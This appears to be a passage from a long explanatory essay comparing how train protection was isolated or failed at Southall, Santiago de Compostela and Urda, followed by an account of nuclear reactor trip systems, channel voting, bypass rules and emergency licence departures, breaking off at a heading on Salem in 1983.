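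In October 1999, just after Uff's hearings began, a local train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, a few miles nearer Paddington, and hit another Great Western express, killing 31 people. The local train had AWS but no ATP. The two accidents ended most of the resistance to automatic braking in Britain, and railways fitted the cheaper TPWS at thousands of signals over the next few years.

The Southall criminal case went differently from the Spanish one. Prosecutors charged Harrison and Great Western Trains with manslaughter, but later dropped the case against Harrison. The judge threw out the manslaughter charge against the company because English law then required prosecutors to identify a senior individual whose own gross negligence could count as the company's. Great Western Trains pleaded guilty to a lesser safety offence and paid a £1.5 million fine. Parliament changed the law on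 corporate manslaughter in 2007.

Crews could still use the isolation switch after the rules became stricter. In March 2015, the crew of *Tangmere*, a steam locomotive hauling a passenger charter train, isolated AWS to get past an automatic brake application near Wootton Bassett in Wiltshire. This also disabled TPWS. The driver, distracted by activity in the cab, then missed a warning signal and passed the red one after it. TPWS could not brake the train, which stopped across a junction that an express had just used. The isolation at Southall had begun with faulty equipment, whereas the *Tangmere* crew used the switch to override a single brake application.

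### The curve at Angrois

The Spanish train was travelling from Madrid to Ferrol. It was an Alvia, a type that can run on both high-speed and older lines. From Ourense it followed more than 80 kilometres of almost straight track, according to The Irish Times' *Automatic braking on rail curve near Santiago de Compostela failed to engage*. The line then leaves a tunnel, descends a gentle slope and enters a tight bend at Angrois, on the edge of Santiago, where the limit is 80 km/h.

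The driver, Francisco José Garzón, was on the telephone with the train's guard, who had called about a stop further along the route. The call lasted 100 seconds, long enough for a train at 200 km/h to cover more than five and a half kilometres. Garzón braked when he realised where he was, which is one reason published speeds for the accident differ. *Analysing the root causes of Spain's high-speed derailment* (Langer, 2016) gives about 190 km/h, and the train had slowed to roughly 180 by the time it left the rails. The sideways force on a train in a curve rises with the square of its speed, so at 180 km/h it was about five times what it would have been at the speed limit. Eighty people died and 144 were injured.

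The train had two protection systems. The older, ASFA, is Spain's national system and works through beacons beside or between the rails at signals. It warns the driver of a restrictive signal and brakes if the driver does not acknowledge the warning or if the train passes a red. It also limited trains of this type to an overall maximum of 200 km/h. The signals before Angrois were clear because the track ahead was free, so nothing triggered ASFA.

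The newer system was the European Train Control System (ETCS), which Spanish sources usually call ERTMS, after the European programme that includes it. A witness told the Congreso de los Diputados, the lower house of Spain's parliament, that ETCS checks the permitted speed at every point of the route and brakes a train that exceeds it. ASFA, the witness said, checks a train only near its beacons because it cannot pass enough data from the track to the train for continuous checks. The witness considered this the main cause of the accident.

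Renfe, the state company that runs the trains, had disconnected ETCS on these Alvias in June 2012, days after they entered service on the line, because the on-board equipment was causing faults and delays. Renfe asked Adif, the state company that manages the track, for permission to run under ASFA instead, and Adif's safety directorate agreed. The arrangement was still in force 13 months later. Garzón had no say in the decision and could not have reconnected the system for this journey on his own authority.

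### Would ETCS have stopped the train?

Drivers and victims' families have often said that an active ERTMS would have prevented the crash, and Bustos (2026), in *Why has Andrés Cortabitarte (Adif) been acquitted in the Angrois trial*, writes that most drivers know this. But ETCS can brake for a curve only if equipment on the track has sent the train data about it, and on this line the track equipment ended about four kilometres before Angrois. An earlier design extended it to Santiago station, but a revision before the line opened ended it where the new railway approached the older tracks around the city.

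A train slowing from 200 to 80 km/h at a steady 0.5 metres per second squared needs about 2.6 kilometres. If ETCS had covered the curve, it would have had to start braking the train about that far before it. But the ETCS section ended more than a kilometre before that point. Reconnecting the train's ETCS equipment alone would therefore still have let Garzón leave the section at full speed, as permitted, and continue under ASFA as he did.

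Reconnection might still have helped by reminding Garzón where he was. When a train leaves an ETCS section, the cab display normally shows a request to acknowledge the change to another system, and the brakes come on if the driver does not respond within a few seconds. At 200 km/h, this request would have appeared about 72 seconds before the curve, probably during the telephone call, although Garzón could have pressed the button and gone on talking.

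So the claim holds only if "active" ETCS means working equipment both on the train and on the track at Angrois. The decision to open the line with nothing enforcing the drop to 80 km/h probably mattered more than the 2012 disconnection, which gets most of the public blame. Another remedy was to use ASFA beacons, which can check a train's speed at a fixed point and brake it if it is going too fast. Adif put some on the approach to the curve soon after the accident.

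### One driver convicted

*Informe final sobre el accidente grave ferroviario nº 0054/2013* (2014), by Spain's rail accident investigation commission (CIAF), attributed the derailment to excessive speed by the driver, Garzón, whose attention was on the call. Renfe and Adif also blamed him. Many survivors and rail analysts strongly disagreed with the report, according to *Have Spanish rail incident investigations been compromised*. The European Commission later sent Spain an infringement letter. Many people connected the letter with this accident, although the Commission's spokesperson did not tie it to any one accident.

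In July 2024, a court in Santiago convicted Garzón and Andrés Cortabitarte, Adif's director of traffic safety when the line opened, of gross negligence and sentenced each to two and a half years in prison. According to Railvolution's *Verdict reached on Angrois derailment*, the contractors had identified the curve as a possible derailment risk and recommended covering it with ETCS on top of ASFA. Cortabitarte nevertheless submitted papers in autumn 2011 stating that the line was ready for use. The case documents listed both the telephone call and the lack of automatic protection as causes of the accident, and treated such protection as legally required where the speed limit fell so abruptly.

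On 23 January 2026, the provincial court of A Coruña overturned Cortabitarte's conviction and upheld Garzón's sentence. Prosecutors had begun the trial seeking the same punishment for both men, but at the last moment joined the state's lawyers in seeking Cortabitarte's acquittal, as Praza Pública's *Dúas xuízas dan a última palabra sobre Angrois* (2026) reported. The courts accepted that the line had defects but could not attribute them to the one Adif official on trial. Praza Pública's *Non foi só erro humano, pero só un home foi condenado* (2026) notes that several judges had complained that the "fragmentation" of the railway industry made it hard to find anyone responsible.

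By July 2026, appeals had reached Spain's Constitutional Court, along with a request that the government pardon Garzón (Europa Press, *Trece años de Angrois*, 2026). In September, the judge responsible for carrying out the sentence supported a partial pardon (RTVE, *La jueza informa a favor del indulto "parcial" al maquinista de Alvia*, 2026). On 15 October, she suspended his prison term until the government decides on the pardon (González, *La jueza frena el ingreso en prisión del maquinista del Alvia*, 2026). In response, the victims' association regretted that nobody was responsible after 13 years (Pérez Vilar, *El maquinista de Angrois recibe «con tranquilidad» la suspensión de su entrada*, 2026).

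The courts punished the company but not the driver after Southall, and did the reverse after Santiago. Yet both countries faced the same legal difficulty. A court can usually connect a driver's lapse with a crash, but a decision to run without protection passes through several offices, and each can say that another was responsible for the risk.

### Who decided, and for how long

| | AWS at Southall | ATP at Southall | ETCS at Santiago |
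|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | A driver isolated it, and the company kept the train in service | Great Western Trains did not require its use | Renfe asked to disconnect it, and Adif agreed |
| Reason | A fault that applied the brakes | Unreliable trial equipment and too few trained drivers | Faults and delays on new trains |
| How long | Hours | Standing practice | 13 months |
| What remained | The driver's own attention to the signals | AWS, when it worked | ASFA, which did not enforce the limit at the curve |

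Only the first of these decisions was made in the cab, and even that one became dangerous because of what managers did next. A driver whose brakes will not release has to do something. People with a telephone, a timetable and other trains to choose from should decide whether the same train then makes another journey of 190 miles at full speed.

The length of an isolation matters as much as its cause. Suppose a driver misses a critical braking point once in 100,000 approaches. If one train makes a single approach without protection, the chance of an accident is one in 100,000. If ten trains a day make the approach for 13 months, it is about one in 25. A risk that seems negligible to a controller deciding about one train can be quite large for a company that leaves the same arrangement in place for a year. A time limit, which ONR prefers for maintenance bypasses in reactors, would have been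 useful here because somebody would have had to decide again whether to keep running without protection.

### The operators' case

Railways have good reasons for letting a train move with its protection isolated. Standing still is a train's safe state, but it becomes less safe the longer it lasts. A fault that keeps applying the brakes can strand hundreds of passengers on a main line and hold other trains behind them at red signals, each of which is another chance for a driver to make a mistake. Passengers may also climb down onto the track, as some did near Lewisham, in south London, in March 2018, after ice had left them stuck for hours. They were close to a live electric rail.

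Renfe could add that its trains were still protected by ASFA, the normal system on much of the Spanish network. ETCS on the new Alvias was unreliable, and a driver dealing with repeated faults and unexpected braking has less attention for the line. Passengers who give up on a late train may also go by car, which is much more dangerous than rail travel.

These arguments justify taking a faulty train to the next place where passengers can get off and staff can repair it. They are a poor defence in the Southall case, because the train was already at a platform in Swansea before it set off again. Great Western Trains could have cancelled the service, swapped the train, turned it so that the working cab led, or sent it at a lower speed with a second person watching the signals. These options would have taken time and money, but they would not have stranded anyone.

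The case for Renfe and Adif is stronger, since ASFA was a recognised substitute and ETCS did not reach the curve. But a substitute has to cover the risks of the particular route. Before agreeing to run high-speed trains under ASFA alone, somebody needed to check the line for places where a driver's lapse would lead to a crash that ASFA could not prevent, and the contractors had already named Angrois as one.

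## The Urda collision of October 2026: a restart order after train protection failed

At about 8:30 in the morning on 28 October 2026, the protection system on the Madrid–Seville high-speed line, LZB, failed, and the trains in the area stopped. Controllers had a few minutes to decide how to restart them, whereas Renfe and Adif had had 13 months to reconsider running trains to Santiago without ETCS. At 8:36 a controller told the driver of an AVE, one of Renfe's high-speed trains, to start again and run normally. At 8:53 the AVE hit the back of another passenger train standing near Urda, in the province of Toledo. Two days later, the provisional death toll was 69.

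### How LZB supervises a train

LZB is short for *Linienzugbeeinflussung*, which roughly means continuous train control. German engineers developed it for trains that run too fast for drivers to rely on trackside signals. At 300 km/h, a train slowing at a steady 0.5 metres per second squared needs almost seven kilometres to stop, and no driver can see a signal that far ahead.

LZB passes information to a train along the whole line, whereas TPWS and ASFA do so only at fixed points. It uses a cable between the rails as a long aerial. The cable's two wires cross over every 100 metres, and equipment on board counts the crossings to work out the train's position. The train sends its position and speed to a computer at a control post, which also receives data from the signalling equipment that detects trains on each section of track. Every second or so, this computer sends the train a new movement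 authority, which gives the distance to the next point where the train must slow down or stop and the speed it must have reached by then.

A second computer, on the train, turns this into a braking curve, much as PTC does. If the train exceeds the speed the braking curve allows, LZB warns the driver and then applies the brakes. On the same line, LZB applied the emergency brake on a train running at 216 km/h when a signal turned red. CIAF (2026) described this case in its note on the Adamuz crash of January 2026, in which one train left the track and hit another, killing 46 people.

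All of this depends on the messages getting through. If they stop, the train has only its last movement authority, and the track ahead may no longer be clear, so it has to stop or slow down enough for its driver to work from ordinary signals. A fault at one control post can force every train in its area to do this at once. The failure is safe as long as all the trains stay where they are, but somebody eventually has to get them moving again.

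### Authority passes to people

At 8:30, Adif received a report of a fault at the Urda communications centre, according to *Double failure revealed in Toledo train disaster* (González, 2026). Trains halted, and from then on the line was in degraded mode. Trains could move only under a fallback called BSL, in which drivers follow the signals beside the track. Controllers at Adif's centre at Atocha station in Madrid exchanged instructions with drivers in logged written messages called *telefonemas*.

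The change moved three decisions from equipment to people.

| Decision | With LZB working | After LZB failed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a train may go | A computer, using train detection | A controller, by written order, and the driver, reading the signals |
| How fast it may go | The braking curve | The controller's order and the driver's judgement |
| What to do if it goes too far | Automatic braking | The driver brakes, or a controller calls in time |

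Some equipment was probably still working. Transport minister Óscar Puente said a stop signal was still active on the line when the controller gave the order. If so, the signalling had detected the danger correctly, but LZB could no longer act on it. ASFA can still brake a train at a red signal, but a driver who believes the controller has given permission to pass can press a button that prevents the braking.

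A written order protects against mishearing, because the driver and the controller can both check the words, but it doesn't protect against an order that is wrong from the start.

The controller released the AVE only about five minutes after the failure, although stationary trains are in a safe state and did not require a quick decision. The pressure to decide quickly came from the timetable and the passengers waiting on board.

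### 28 October, minute by minute

AITAT, the authority that has replaced CIAF, published a first note on the accident on 29 October. The note covers what investigators had gathered in 24 hours and contains no final conclusions (Bustos, 2026, *AITAT details Urda accident in first report*). It puts the failure at 8:31 and the impact at 8:53. It omits the conversations between drivers and controllers and the distance the AVE ran (Arqué Nueno, 2026, *El primer informe de l'accident a Toledo*).

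Other accounts supply some of this. ABC News' *Spain's latest deadly train crash puts human error and systemic failure* (2026) gives the time of the order and the positions of the trains. *Urda rail investigation reveals third train continued on opposite track* (Sáiz-Pardo, 2026) describes a preliminary reconstruction of the trains' movements.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:30–8:31 | LZB fails. Six trains are on the affected 63 kilometres of line |
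| 8:36 | A controller tells the driver of AVE 2080, bound for Seville, to restart at normal speed. Iryo 6076, also bound for Seville, is standing 25 km ahead |
| 8:39 | AVE 2061, bound for Madrid on the other track, stops at kilometre 125.2 |
| 8:43 | First clear sign that AVE 2080 is moving |
| About 8:47 | AVE 2080 is averaging 214 km/h |
| 8:51 | AVE 2080 reaches a calculated 236 km/h near kilometre 111, then slows to an average of 181 km/h |
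| 8:52 | AVE 2061 starts moving slowly towards Madrid |
| 8:53 | AVE 2080 hits Iryo 6076 at kilometre 118.8, at an estimated 160 to 200 km/h |

Iryo is a private company that competes with Renfe on the line. The driver of its train had also tried to restart, but could not override the automatic stop and told the controller so. The train was standing at the entry signal to Urda station when the AVE hit it. The AVE's leading car drove into the Iryo's last one, and both ended up overturned at the foot of an embankment. The two trains carried 538 people, 386 of them on the AVE. AITAT reported 69 dead and more than 200 injured, and warned that both figures could change.

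The automatic stop kept the Iryo stationary, which is normally the safe state for a train. But a stationary train is safe only while something also holds back the trains behind it. LZB would have held back the AVE, but it had failed, so nobody could safely release the AVE without first finding out where the Iryo was.

There was time to correct the order. Seven minutes passed before the AVE clearly moved, and about nine more before the impact. Even at 8:51 the AVE was nearly eight kilometres from the Iryo. At an emergency braking rate of 0.9 metres per second squared, it needed about 2.4 kilometres to stop from 236 km/h. A radio call at 8:51 would have left the AVE's driver more than a minute to start braking.

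Other trains were moving besides AVE 2080. Sáiz-Pardo reports that an Avant, a regional high-speed train, also ran through the area, although the rules required all traffic on that section to halt. AVE 2061 set off towards the site barely a minute before the collision. It averaged between 34 and 73 km/h and, after another stop, halted about two kilometres from the wreckage. Even at 73 km/h it could have stopped within about 230 metres. A train coming the other way at the speed of AVE 2080 would have had far less chance of avoiding any wreckage on its own track.

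### What investigators had still to establish

The failure of LZB, the order to run normally, the Iryo's position and the approximate impact speed are reasonably well established. AITAT also concluded that a chain of failures, instructions and actions led to the collision, and that the barriers that should have prevented it did not work, but it had not yet explained why.

In the first days, investigators had collected the signalling logs from Urda and the message log and recorded conversations from Atocha, but they had not read the trains' data recorders, and the drivers and controllers were not fit for interview. The logs and recordings should show when the Iryo driver reported that she was stuck. If her message came before 8:43, the controllers knew about a stationary train before the AVE had clearly moved. If it came much later, the original order looks less like a failure to act on her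 report and more like a failure to check the line.

Nobody had explained why the Iryo could not restart, and Renfe said on the day that it did not know. The remedies for a fault on the train would be quite different from those for an automatic stop that worked as designed.

The AVE's recorder should also show what its driver saw and did. The drop from 236 to 181 km/h may mean that the driver braked on seeing the other train, or was slowing for Urda. The 236 km/h figure is odd because ASFA held the trains at Santiago to 200 km/h. If the same limit applied here, either ASFA was not enforcing it or the calculated speed is too high.

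### The driver who refused

Controllers gave at least one other driver a similar order that morning, and that driver refused it. Sáiz-Pardo reports that AITAT and the Guardia Civil, the police force investigating the accident, have both confirmed this. El Español's *Los investigadores creen que "la cadena de averías, instrucciones y acciones* (2026) reports the minister's account that the driver objected that these conditions did not allow "normal" running, and the control centre agreed.

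The wrong order was probably more than a slip of the tongue, since controllers gave it to more than one train. Diario Sabemos' *Los operadores de Adif aplicaron una norma errónea de circulación* (2026) reported that the recordings show controllers applying the wrong operating rule, one that set no speed limit for trains heading towards an occupied section. A controller who has misunderstood the rule will repeat the mistake with every train, so the orders are no more independent than two protection channels with the same fault.

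The refusal also shows that a driver could recognise the error from the cab. The driver only had to know that LZB had failed and that normal running was therefore wrong, not where all six trains were. The same check by the driver failed on AVE 2080, but that driver may not have had the same information. The wording of the message, the signal ahead and the driver's experience of earlier failures could all have differed.

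If the control centre accepted the objection before 8:53, controllers had a clear reason to review every order they had already given, and perhaps time to stop the AVE. Because other trains may have been given the same mistaken order, railways could require a controller who withdraws an order as mistaken to stop all the trains that received a similar one.

Still, a driver's willingness to object is a weak basis for protecting trains at 200 km/h. If controllers gave a wrong order in one case in 100 after a failure, and drivers caught half of these, one order in 200 would be wrong and go unchallenged. If each failure stopped six trains that each needed an order to restart, this would happen about once in 33 failures. Most such orders would not cause a collision, because the track ahead would be free. But the risk depends heavily on how often the protection system fails, which is the unions'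 main complaint.

### The minister and the unions

Puente called the order "erroneous" and the circumstances "inexplicable", given that another train was standing ahead and a signal was red. He mostly blamed the controller's judgement. Renfe similarly said on the day of the accident that its train had run as instructed.

The controllers' union, SCF, replied that the minister was blaming a worker whose conditions had been getting worse. Its spokesperson, Raquel Ayllón, told the Associated Press that controllers regularly have more work than they can safely handle and had spent years asking for more staff. She considered human error understandable, but not a safety system that keeps failing. SEMAF, the train drivers' union, said that LZB had repeatedly gone offline and that Adif should already have replaced it. The system is about 30 years old, and Adif is phasing it out.

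Some evidence supports the complaint about equipment. Euronews' *Un registro de Adif revela 4 fallos técnicos antes del choque* (2026) reported that Adif's log shows four technical failures before the collision. Diario Sabemos' *La CIAF ya advirtió en 2024, un año antes de Adamuz* (2026) counted nine repeated signalling failures. According to González's newspaper, *Sur in English*, drivers of AVE trains from Málaga reported that the signalling at the same place had been faulty the day before. The evidence on staffing is weaker so far. The duty roster and the message log would be needed to show how many trains and calls the controller was handling at 8:36.

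Both sides have an interest in their version. Puente was under pressure to resign, a month before a general election, and a minister can survive a single controller's mistake more easily than a neglected railway. The unions represent the people Puente was blaming, and they had already planned a strike over safety for the day after the accident.

The two accounts are compatible, because an overworked controller can make a serious mistake on a line where the equipment fails too often. The minister's version explains why this AVE moved, but not why one person's mistake was enough to send 386 people towards a stationary train at full speed. AITAT has said it will examine organisational causes as well as the faults in LZB, and a judge is conducting a separate investigation.

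Redondo (2026) reported in *El controlador de Atocha que ordenó que el AVE continuara* that the controller who gave the order declined to testify to the Guardia Civil. That is a common choice for someone who may face charges and is little evidence of what happened, but it may slow the search for causes. Several unions also called the leak of the control room recordings irresponsible. After Santiago, the courts spent years on individual blame, and controllers who expect the same have little reason to speak freely about how they work.

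### Earlier warnings

On 16 May 2011, a Renfe high-speed train on the Madrid–Seville line passed an entry signal showing stop at Los Gavilanes, just outside Madrid, and almost hit another passenger train, according to CIAF's *Investigación del incidente nº 0023/2011 ocurrido el 16.05.2011* (2012).

The warning most similar to Urda came on another line on 25 June 2024, when AVE 05903 passed a stop signal at Cuenca's high-speed station, according to elDiario.es' *La comisión de accidentes pidió en 2024 reforzar protocolos* (2026). The train was running under ERTMS Level 1, a form of the European system that sends data to trains at fixed points, so replacing LZB would not by itself remove the risk.

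CIAF warned afterwards that a visual check was the "only barrier", according to Diario de Navarra's *Expertos ferroviarios avisaron del riesgo de choque por fallo humano* (2026). El Español's *La CIAF exigió en 2024 reforzar el sistema y los protocolos* (2026) reported that the commission considered the controllers' check liable to fail and asked for technical measures to reduce the risk. The newspapers disagree on whether this warning dates from 2024 or 2025. Diario de Navarra's *La CIAF exigió sin éxito a Adif en julio* (2026) reported that CIAF also pressed Adif in July to review its procedures, without success. CIAF warned that protection against some collisions depended completely on people.

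Adif's response is disputed. Qué!'s *Adif rechazó tres recomendaciones de seguridad ferroviaria* (2026) reported that the company rejected three of CIAF's five recommendations and did not revise its procedures for LZB. Adif denied rejecting the recommendations in general, according to Crónica Central's *Adif niega haber rechazado las recomendaciones de seguridad de la CIAF* (2026), and also denied holding back spending on maintenance. Both statements about the recommendations can be true, since rejecting three of five is not rejecting them all. It is more important to know which three Adif rejected and whether it adopted other safeguards in their place.

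Spain's rail safety agency had given a more specific warning after the Adamuz crash in January. El Español's *La Agencia de Seguridad Ferroviaria alertó de fallos de comunicación* (2026) reported that the agency had found problems in communication between Adif and drivers. The agency recommended that trains run on sight in emergencies, slowly enough to stop short of any obstacle the driver can see, and that staff make sure sections are free of trains. Either measure would probably have prevented the Urda collision.

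Warnings like these look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. Adif receives many recommendations, the Cuenca incident involved different equipment, and new technical barriers can take years to design and approve. But none of this excuses the procedures, because telling controllers and drivers to run on sight after a failure requires training and some lost time, but no new equipment.

### The new rules

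Crónica Central reported that by 2 November Renfe had limited trains to 40 km/h when LZB fails and required confirmation that the section ahead is empty.

The speed limit is the stronger measure because it still helps if everyone else is wrong. A train can make an emergency stop from 40 km/h in about 70 metres, so a driver who is watching the track has a good chance of stopping short of a stationary train they weren't told about. Confirming that the section is empty is a smaller change, because someone at the control centre presumably still has to look at the right part of a screen and report it correctly. CIAF had called that kind of check liable to fail.

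At the 40 km/h limit, a train would take about 95 minutes to cover all 63 kilometres, and each train behind it would have to wait for an empty section. When LZB fails often, controllers and drivers will come under pressure to treat the limit as excessive. The American limit of 59 mph (95 km/h) for passenger trains without working PTC delays traffic much less, but relies on the driver obeying every signal. A compromise would be to require 40 km/h only until the train passes a signal showing that the next section is clear.

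Renfe's rule also applies only to Renfe. Iryo runs trains on the same track, and Adif issues the orders, so a limit must cover every operator to protect every train.

ETCS, which is due to replace LZB on Spanish high-speed lines, has a mode called Staff Responsible that lets a train move without a normal movement authority. The driver must check that the track is clear, but the computer still enforces a speed limit rather than relying on the driver to follow a handbook rule. The limit is 40 km/h unless the national railway chooses another figure. If AVE 2080 had been under a limit like that, it would have travelled less than seven kilometres by 8:53, even with the controller's mistaken order, and would have been about 18 kilometres short of the Iryo.

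## The automatic reactor trip and its failure at Salem in 1983

When LZB failed near Urda, the trains stopped because its designers had made them brake on any loss of contact. Reactor designers apply the same principle to a loss of power. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, and the rods fall when the current stops. An automatic trip therefore only has to cut the current. At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey in February 1983, the automatic trip failed twice in four days, and operators shut the reactor down by hand.

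### From sensor to falling rods

In a pressurised water reactor, pumps push water through the core, where it heats up, and then through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. If that second supply runs low, the reactor loses its main way of removing heat. Both of Salem's failures began with a low water level in a steam generator.

Several instruments measure the water level in each steam generator. The weight of the water creates a pressure difference between two points in the vessel, and each instrument converts this difference into an electric current. A circuit called a bistable compares the current with the setpoint, the reading at which the designer decided the reactor must trip. The bistable powers a relay while the level is above the setpoint and cuts the power when the level falls below it.

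The relays from all the channels feed two identical sets of voting logic, train A and train B. Each train counts the channels that signal a trip. If there are enough, commonly two out of four, the train cuts the voltage to the undervoltage coil, a small electromagnet on its own trip breaker. This coil normally holds back a spring. When the coil loses voltage, the spring moves a lever that releases the breaker's latch, and the breaker opens.

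The two trip breakers are in series on the line that supplies the rod drives, so either can cut the power. The grippers then let go and the rods drop into the core under their own weight. A 12-foot fall would take about 0.9 seconds in a vacuum, but water and narrow guide tubes slow the drop to roughly two seconds. The rods absorb neutrons as soon as they enter the core, whereas the rods at Chernobyl in 1986 at first increased the reactor's power.

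Because every step up to the breaker works by removing power, a broken wire or a blown fuse has the same effect as a real trip signal. The fault shows up immediately as a tripped channel instead of staying hidden until an emergency. The design also causes some extra spurious trips, which plants reduce by giving the channels separate power supplies with batteries.

Other protective actions cannot work this way. Emergency cooling pumps need electricity to run, so plants have diesel generators for them. Designers also usually require power to start the spray system inside the reactor building, because otherwise a blown fuse could drench the equipment there.

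Even in the trip, the principle covers only the electrical part. After the voltage disappears, a spring still has to move a lever, which may not move if it is worn or sticky.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose that each of four channels fails to act on 1 per cent of the occasions when it should, and that the failures are independent. A system that needs two votes fails only if at least three channels fail together. If *p* is the chance that one channel fails, the chance of this is

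4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴ = 0.00000397

or about 4 in a million. The first term covers the four ways in which exactly three channels can fail, and the second covers the failure of all four.

Suppose also that each channel wrongly calls for a trip 1 per cent of the time. Two wrong votes are enough to shut the reactor down. If *q* is the chance of one wrong vote, the chance of at least two is

6*q*²(1 − *q*)² + 4*q*³(1 − *q*) + *q*⁴ = 0.00059

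or about 6 in 10,000. The same method gives the figures for simpler arrangements.

| Votes needed | Fails to act | Trips spuriously |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| One out of two | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 100 |
| Two out of two | 2 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two out of three | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Two out of four | 4 in a million | 6 in 10,000 |

Adding a second channel and tripping the reactor when either one signals (one out of two) makes missed trips 100 times rarer than with a single channel but doubles the spurious trips. Requiring both channels to signal (two out of two) has the opposite effect. Voting among three or four channels reduces both missed and spurious trips compared with a single channel, which moving the setpoint cannot do.

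The fourth channel is also useful during maintenance. If technicians bypass one channel to test it, the system needs two votes from the remaining three, and a missed trip becomes about 75 times more likely. They can instead leave the channel under test in its tripped state, so that one more vote shuts the reactor down. The chance of a missed trip is then about 1 in a million, but the chance of a spurious trip rises to 3 in 100. Plant owners dislike leaving a channel tripped because of the spurious trips, and regulators dislike long bypasses.

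### When the channels fail together

These calculations multiply probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose that 5 per cent of a channel's failures have a cause that disables all four channels, such as a technician calibrating them all with the same faulty instrument. The system then fails from shared causes 5 times in 10,000, more than 100 times the rate calculated for independent failures. A fifth channel would not change this figure. Shared failures would be rarer than independent ones only if fewer than one channel failure in 2,500 had a shared cause, which would be very hard to show for a real plant.

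The trip breakers are more vulnerable to a shared fault than the sensors. A plant may have dozens of instruments of several kinds, but all their trip signals pass through two breakers of the same design, which the same people maintain. When NRC staff calculated how often plants should test their breakers, they used one model that treated the breakers as independent and another that treated the pair as a single system.

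How often both breakers are stuck at once depends heavily on whether their faults are independent. A hidden fault lasts, on average, for half the time between tests. If a breaker develops a fault once in 20 years and staff test it every month, it will be stuck for about 0.2 per cent of the time. If whatever sticks one breaker always sticks the other, both will be stuck for that same 0.2 per cent. If the faults are independent, both will be stuck for only about 6 parts in a million. The actual figure is somewhere between these two, and a few years of records from a few dozen plants are hardly enough to show where.

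### Starting, stopping and blocking protection

American rules on who may interfere with a protection system come largely from IEEE 603, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Like the IAEA's guide, its clause "Completion of protective action" requires protective actions to latch until an operator deliberately resets them (IEEE, 2009).

A reactor trip is hard to interrupt or reverse quickly, largely for physical reasons. The rods drop within seconds, the breakers will not stay closed while the trip signal is present, and the drives typically need more than three minutes to lift the rods out again. The clause matters more for emergency cooling, which may have to run for hours.

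Engineers have disagreed about what counts as stopping a protective action too soon. Heil (1986) recounted in *Automatic Termination of a Protective Action* that some of those voting on the 1980 edition of the standard asked whether the demand for deliberate operator action ruled out equipment that switches itself off. A pump that stops when a tank is full could be an example. The committee clarified the wording. The standard also allows operators to intervene deliberately, as they did at Three Mile Island in 1979 when they cut back the emergency cooling.

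Start-up bypasses also have set conditions. A typical Westinghouse reactor has a trip at 25 per cent power, which operators can block once two of four channels show more than 10 per cent. If three of the four later fall below 10 per cent, the system restores the trip automatically.

Testing a trip breaker while the reactor is running requires another kind of bypass. Staff close a second breaker that carries the current around the one under test. While it is closed, only one train can trip the reactor. An interlock prevents staff from bypassing both trains at once. IEEE 603 also requires the control room to display any protection that staff have bypassed or deliberately put out of service, so that an incoming shift can see what the previous one switched off. If staff expect to use a bypass more than once a year while the protection is needed, the display must come on automatically.

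Operators can always trip the reactor by hand. The standard requires a manual control for every automatic protective action, and the control must take few steps and depend on as little equipment as possible. The operator and the machine in effect form a one-out-of-two system, in which either can shut the reactor down and neither can stop the other from doing so. This makes missed trips rarer and unnecessary ones more common, which is sensible when an unnecessary trip usually loses a day or so of output and a missed one could wreck the plant.

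The IAEA's 30-minute guideline has an American counterpart, the American Nuclear Society's standard ANS-58.8. According to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of engineering standards, ANS-58.8 sets minimum times for operators to respond after an automatic trip. If the plant needs an action sooner than that, the designer cannot assume a person will take it and has to automate it. The times are used in design calculations and do not stop an operator from acting sooner.

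It is less clear how much such criteria reduce the risk. The NRC estimated that operators accounted for about 40 per cent of the total risk from American plants, half of it in the short-term response to accidents. But it expected formal criteria for operator actions to remove only about 1 per cent of the total risk. Both figures depend on assumed rates of human error and on accident frequencies from a 1975 study, so they are rough at best.

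### Departing from the licence in an emergency

A reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which limit how the plant may run and list what equipment must be in service. The people who write them cannot foresee every emergency. In 1982 the NRC proposed a rule clarifying that a plant may depart from these limits when this is immediately needed to protect public health and safety. The rule became section 50.54(x) of the federal regulations in 1983.

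The rule applies only when the action is needed immediately to protect the public and there is no obvious way to give adequate or equivalent protection within the licence. Under the next paragraph, 50.54(y), a licensed senior operator must approve the action beforehand. The NRC later issued a notice about this requirement, *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*. A plant may require more signatures, but a manager without a senior operator's licence cannot approve the action instead. The plant must also tell the NRC within an hour.

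For example, technical specifications limit how fast operators may cool a reactor, often to 100 degrees Fahrenheit an hour, because sudden cooling strains the steel vessel. Suppose a leak is draining the reactor faster than its high-pressure pumps can refill it. Cooling the reactor faster would lower the pressure enough for larger pumps to add water. If the operators cannot quickly keep the core covered any other way, they may exceed the limit.

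This authority applies to legal limits and doesn't change the equipment, so interlocks still block what they were built to block and the rods still fall. The rule helps little when operators have misunderstood the situation, since a mistaken senior operator can sincerely believe that both conditions are met. But it does remove the fear of punishment for doing the right thing. It also gives the decision to someone at the plant who is trained on it, whereas the drivers near Urda had to choose between a distant controller's order and their own doubts.

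The NRC (2026) kept the same arrangement in Part 53, a new set of rules for licensing reactors, which it published on 30 March. Part 53 distinguishes plants that need human action to limit the effects of an accident from plants designed to do so without it. Even at the second kind, a licensed operator must approve any emergency departure, according to *Facility licensee requirements*, in the eCFR.

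The same section allows more automation in ordinary running. A plant may vary its output to follow demand for electricity if an operator, an automatic control system, or a protection system with more cautious setpoints than usual can immediately block any demand that would endanger the plant. Part 53 therefore allows equipment to block an unsafe request from the grid without an operator, but only a person can decide to go outside the licence.

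Another provision lets a plant depart from its licence in a national security emergency, which Congress or the President must establish by law or order. National security objectives must immediately require the departure, and the plant must have no obvious way of meeting them within the licence. The national command authority, at the top of the military chain of command, sets these objectives through the NRC, and they need not have anything to do with the reactor's safety. *Specific terms and conditions of licenses*, in the eCFR, gives this power to plants under Part 53, and the eCFR has a matching paragraph for plants under the older rules.

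### Salem, 22 and 25 February 1983

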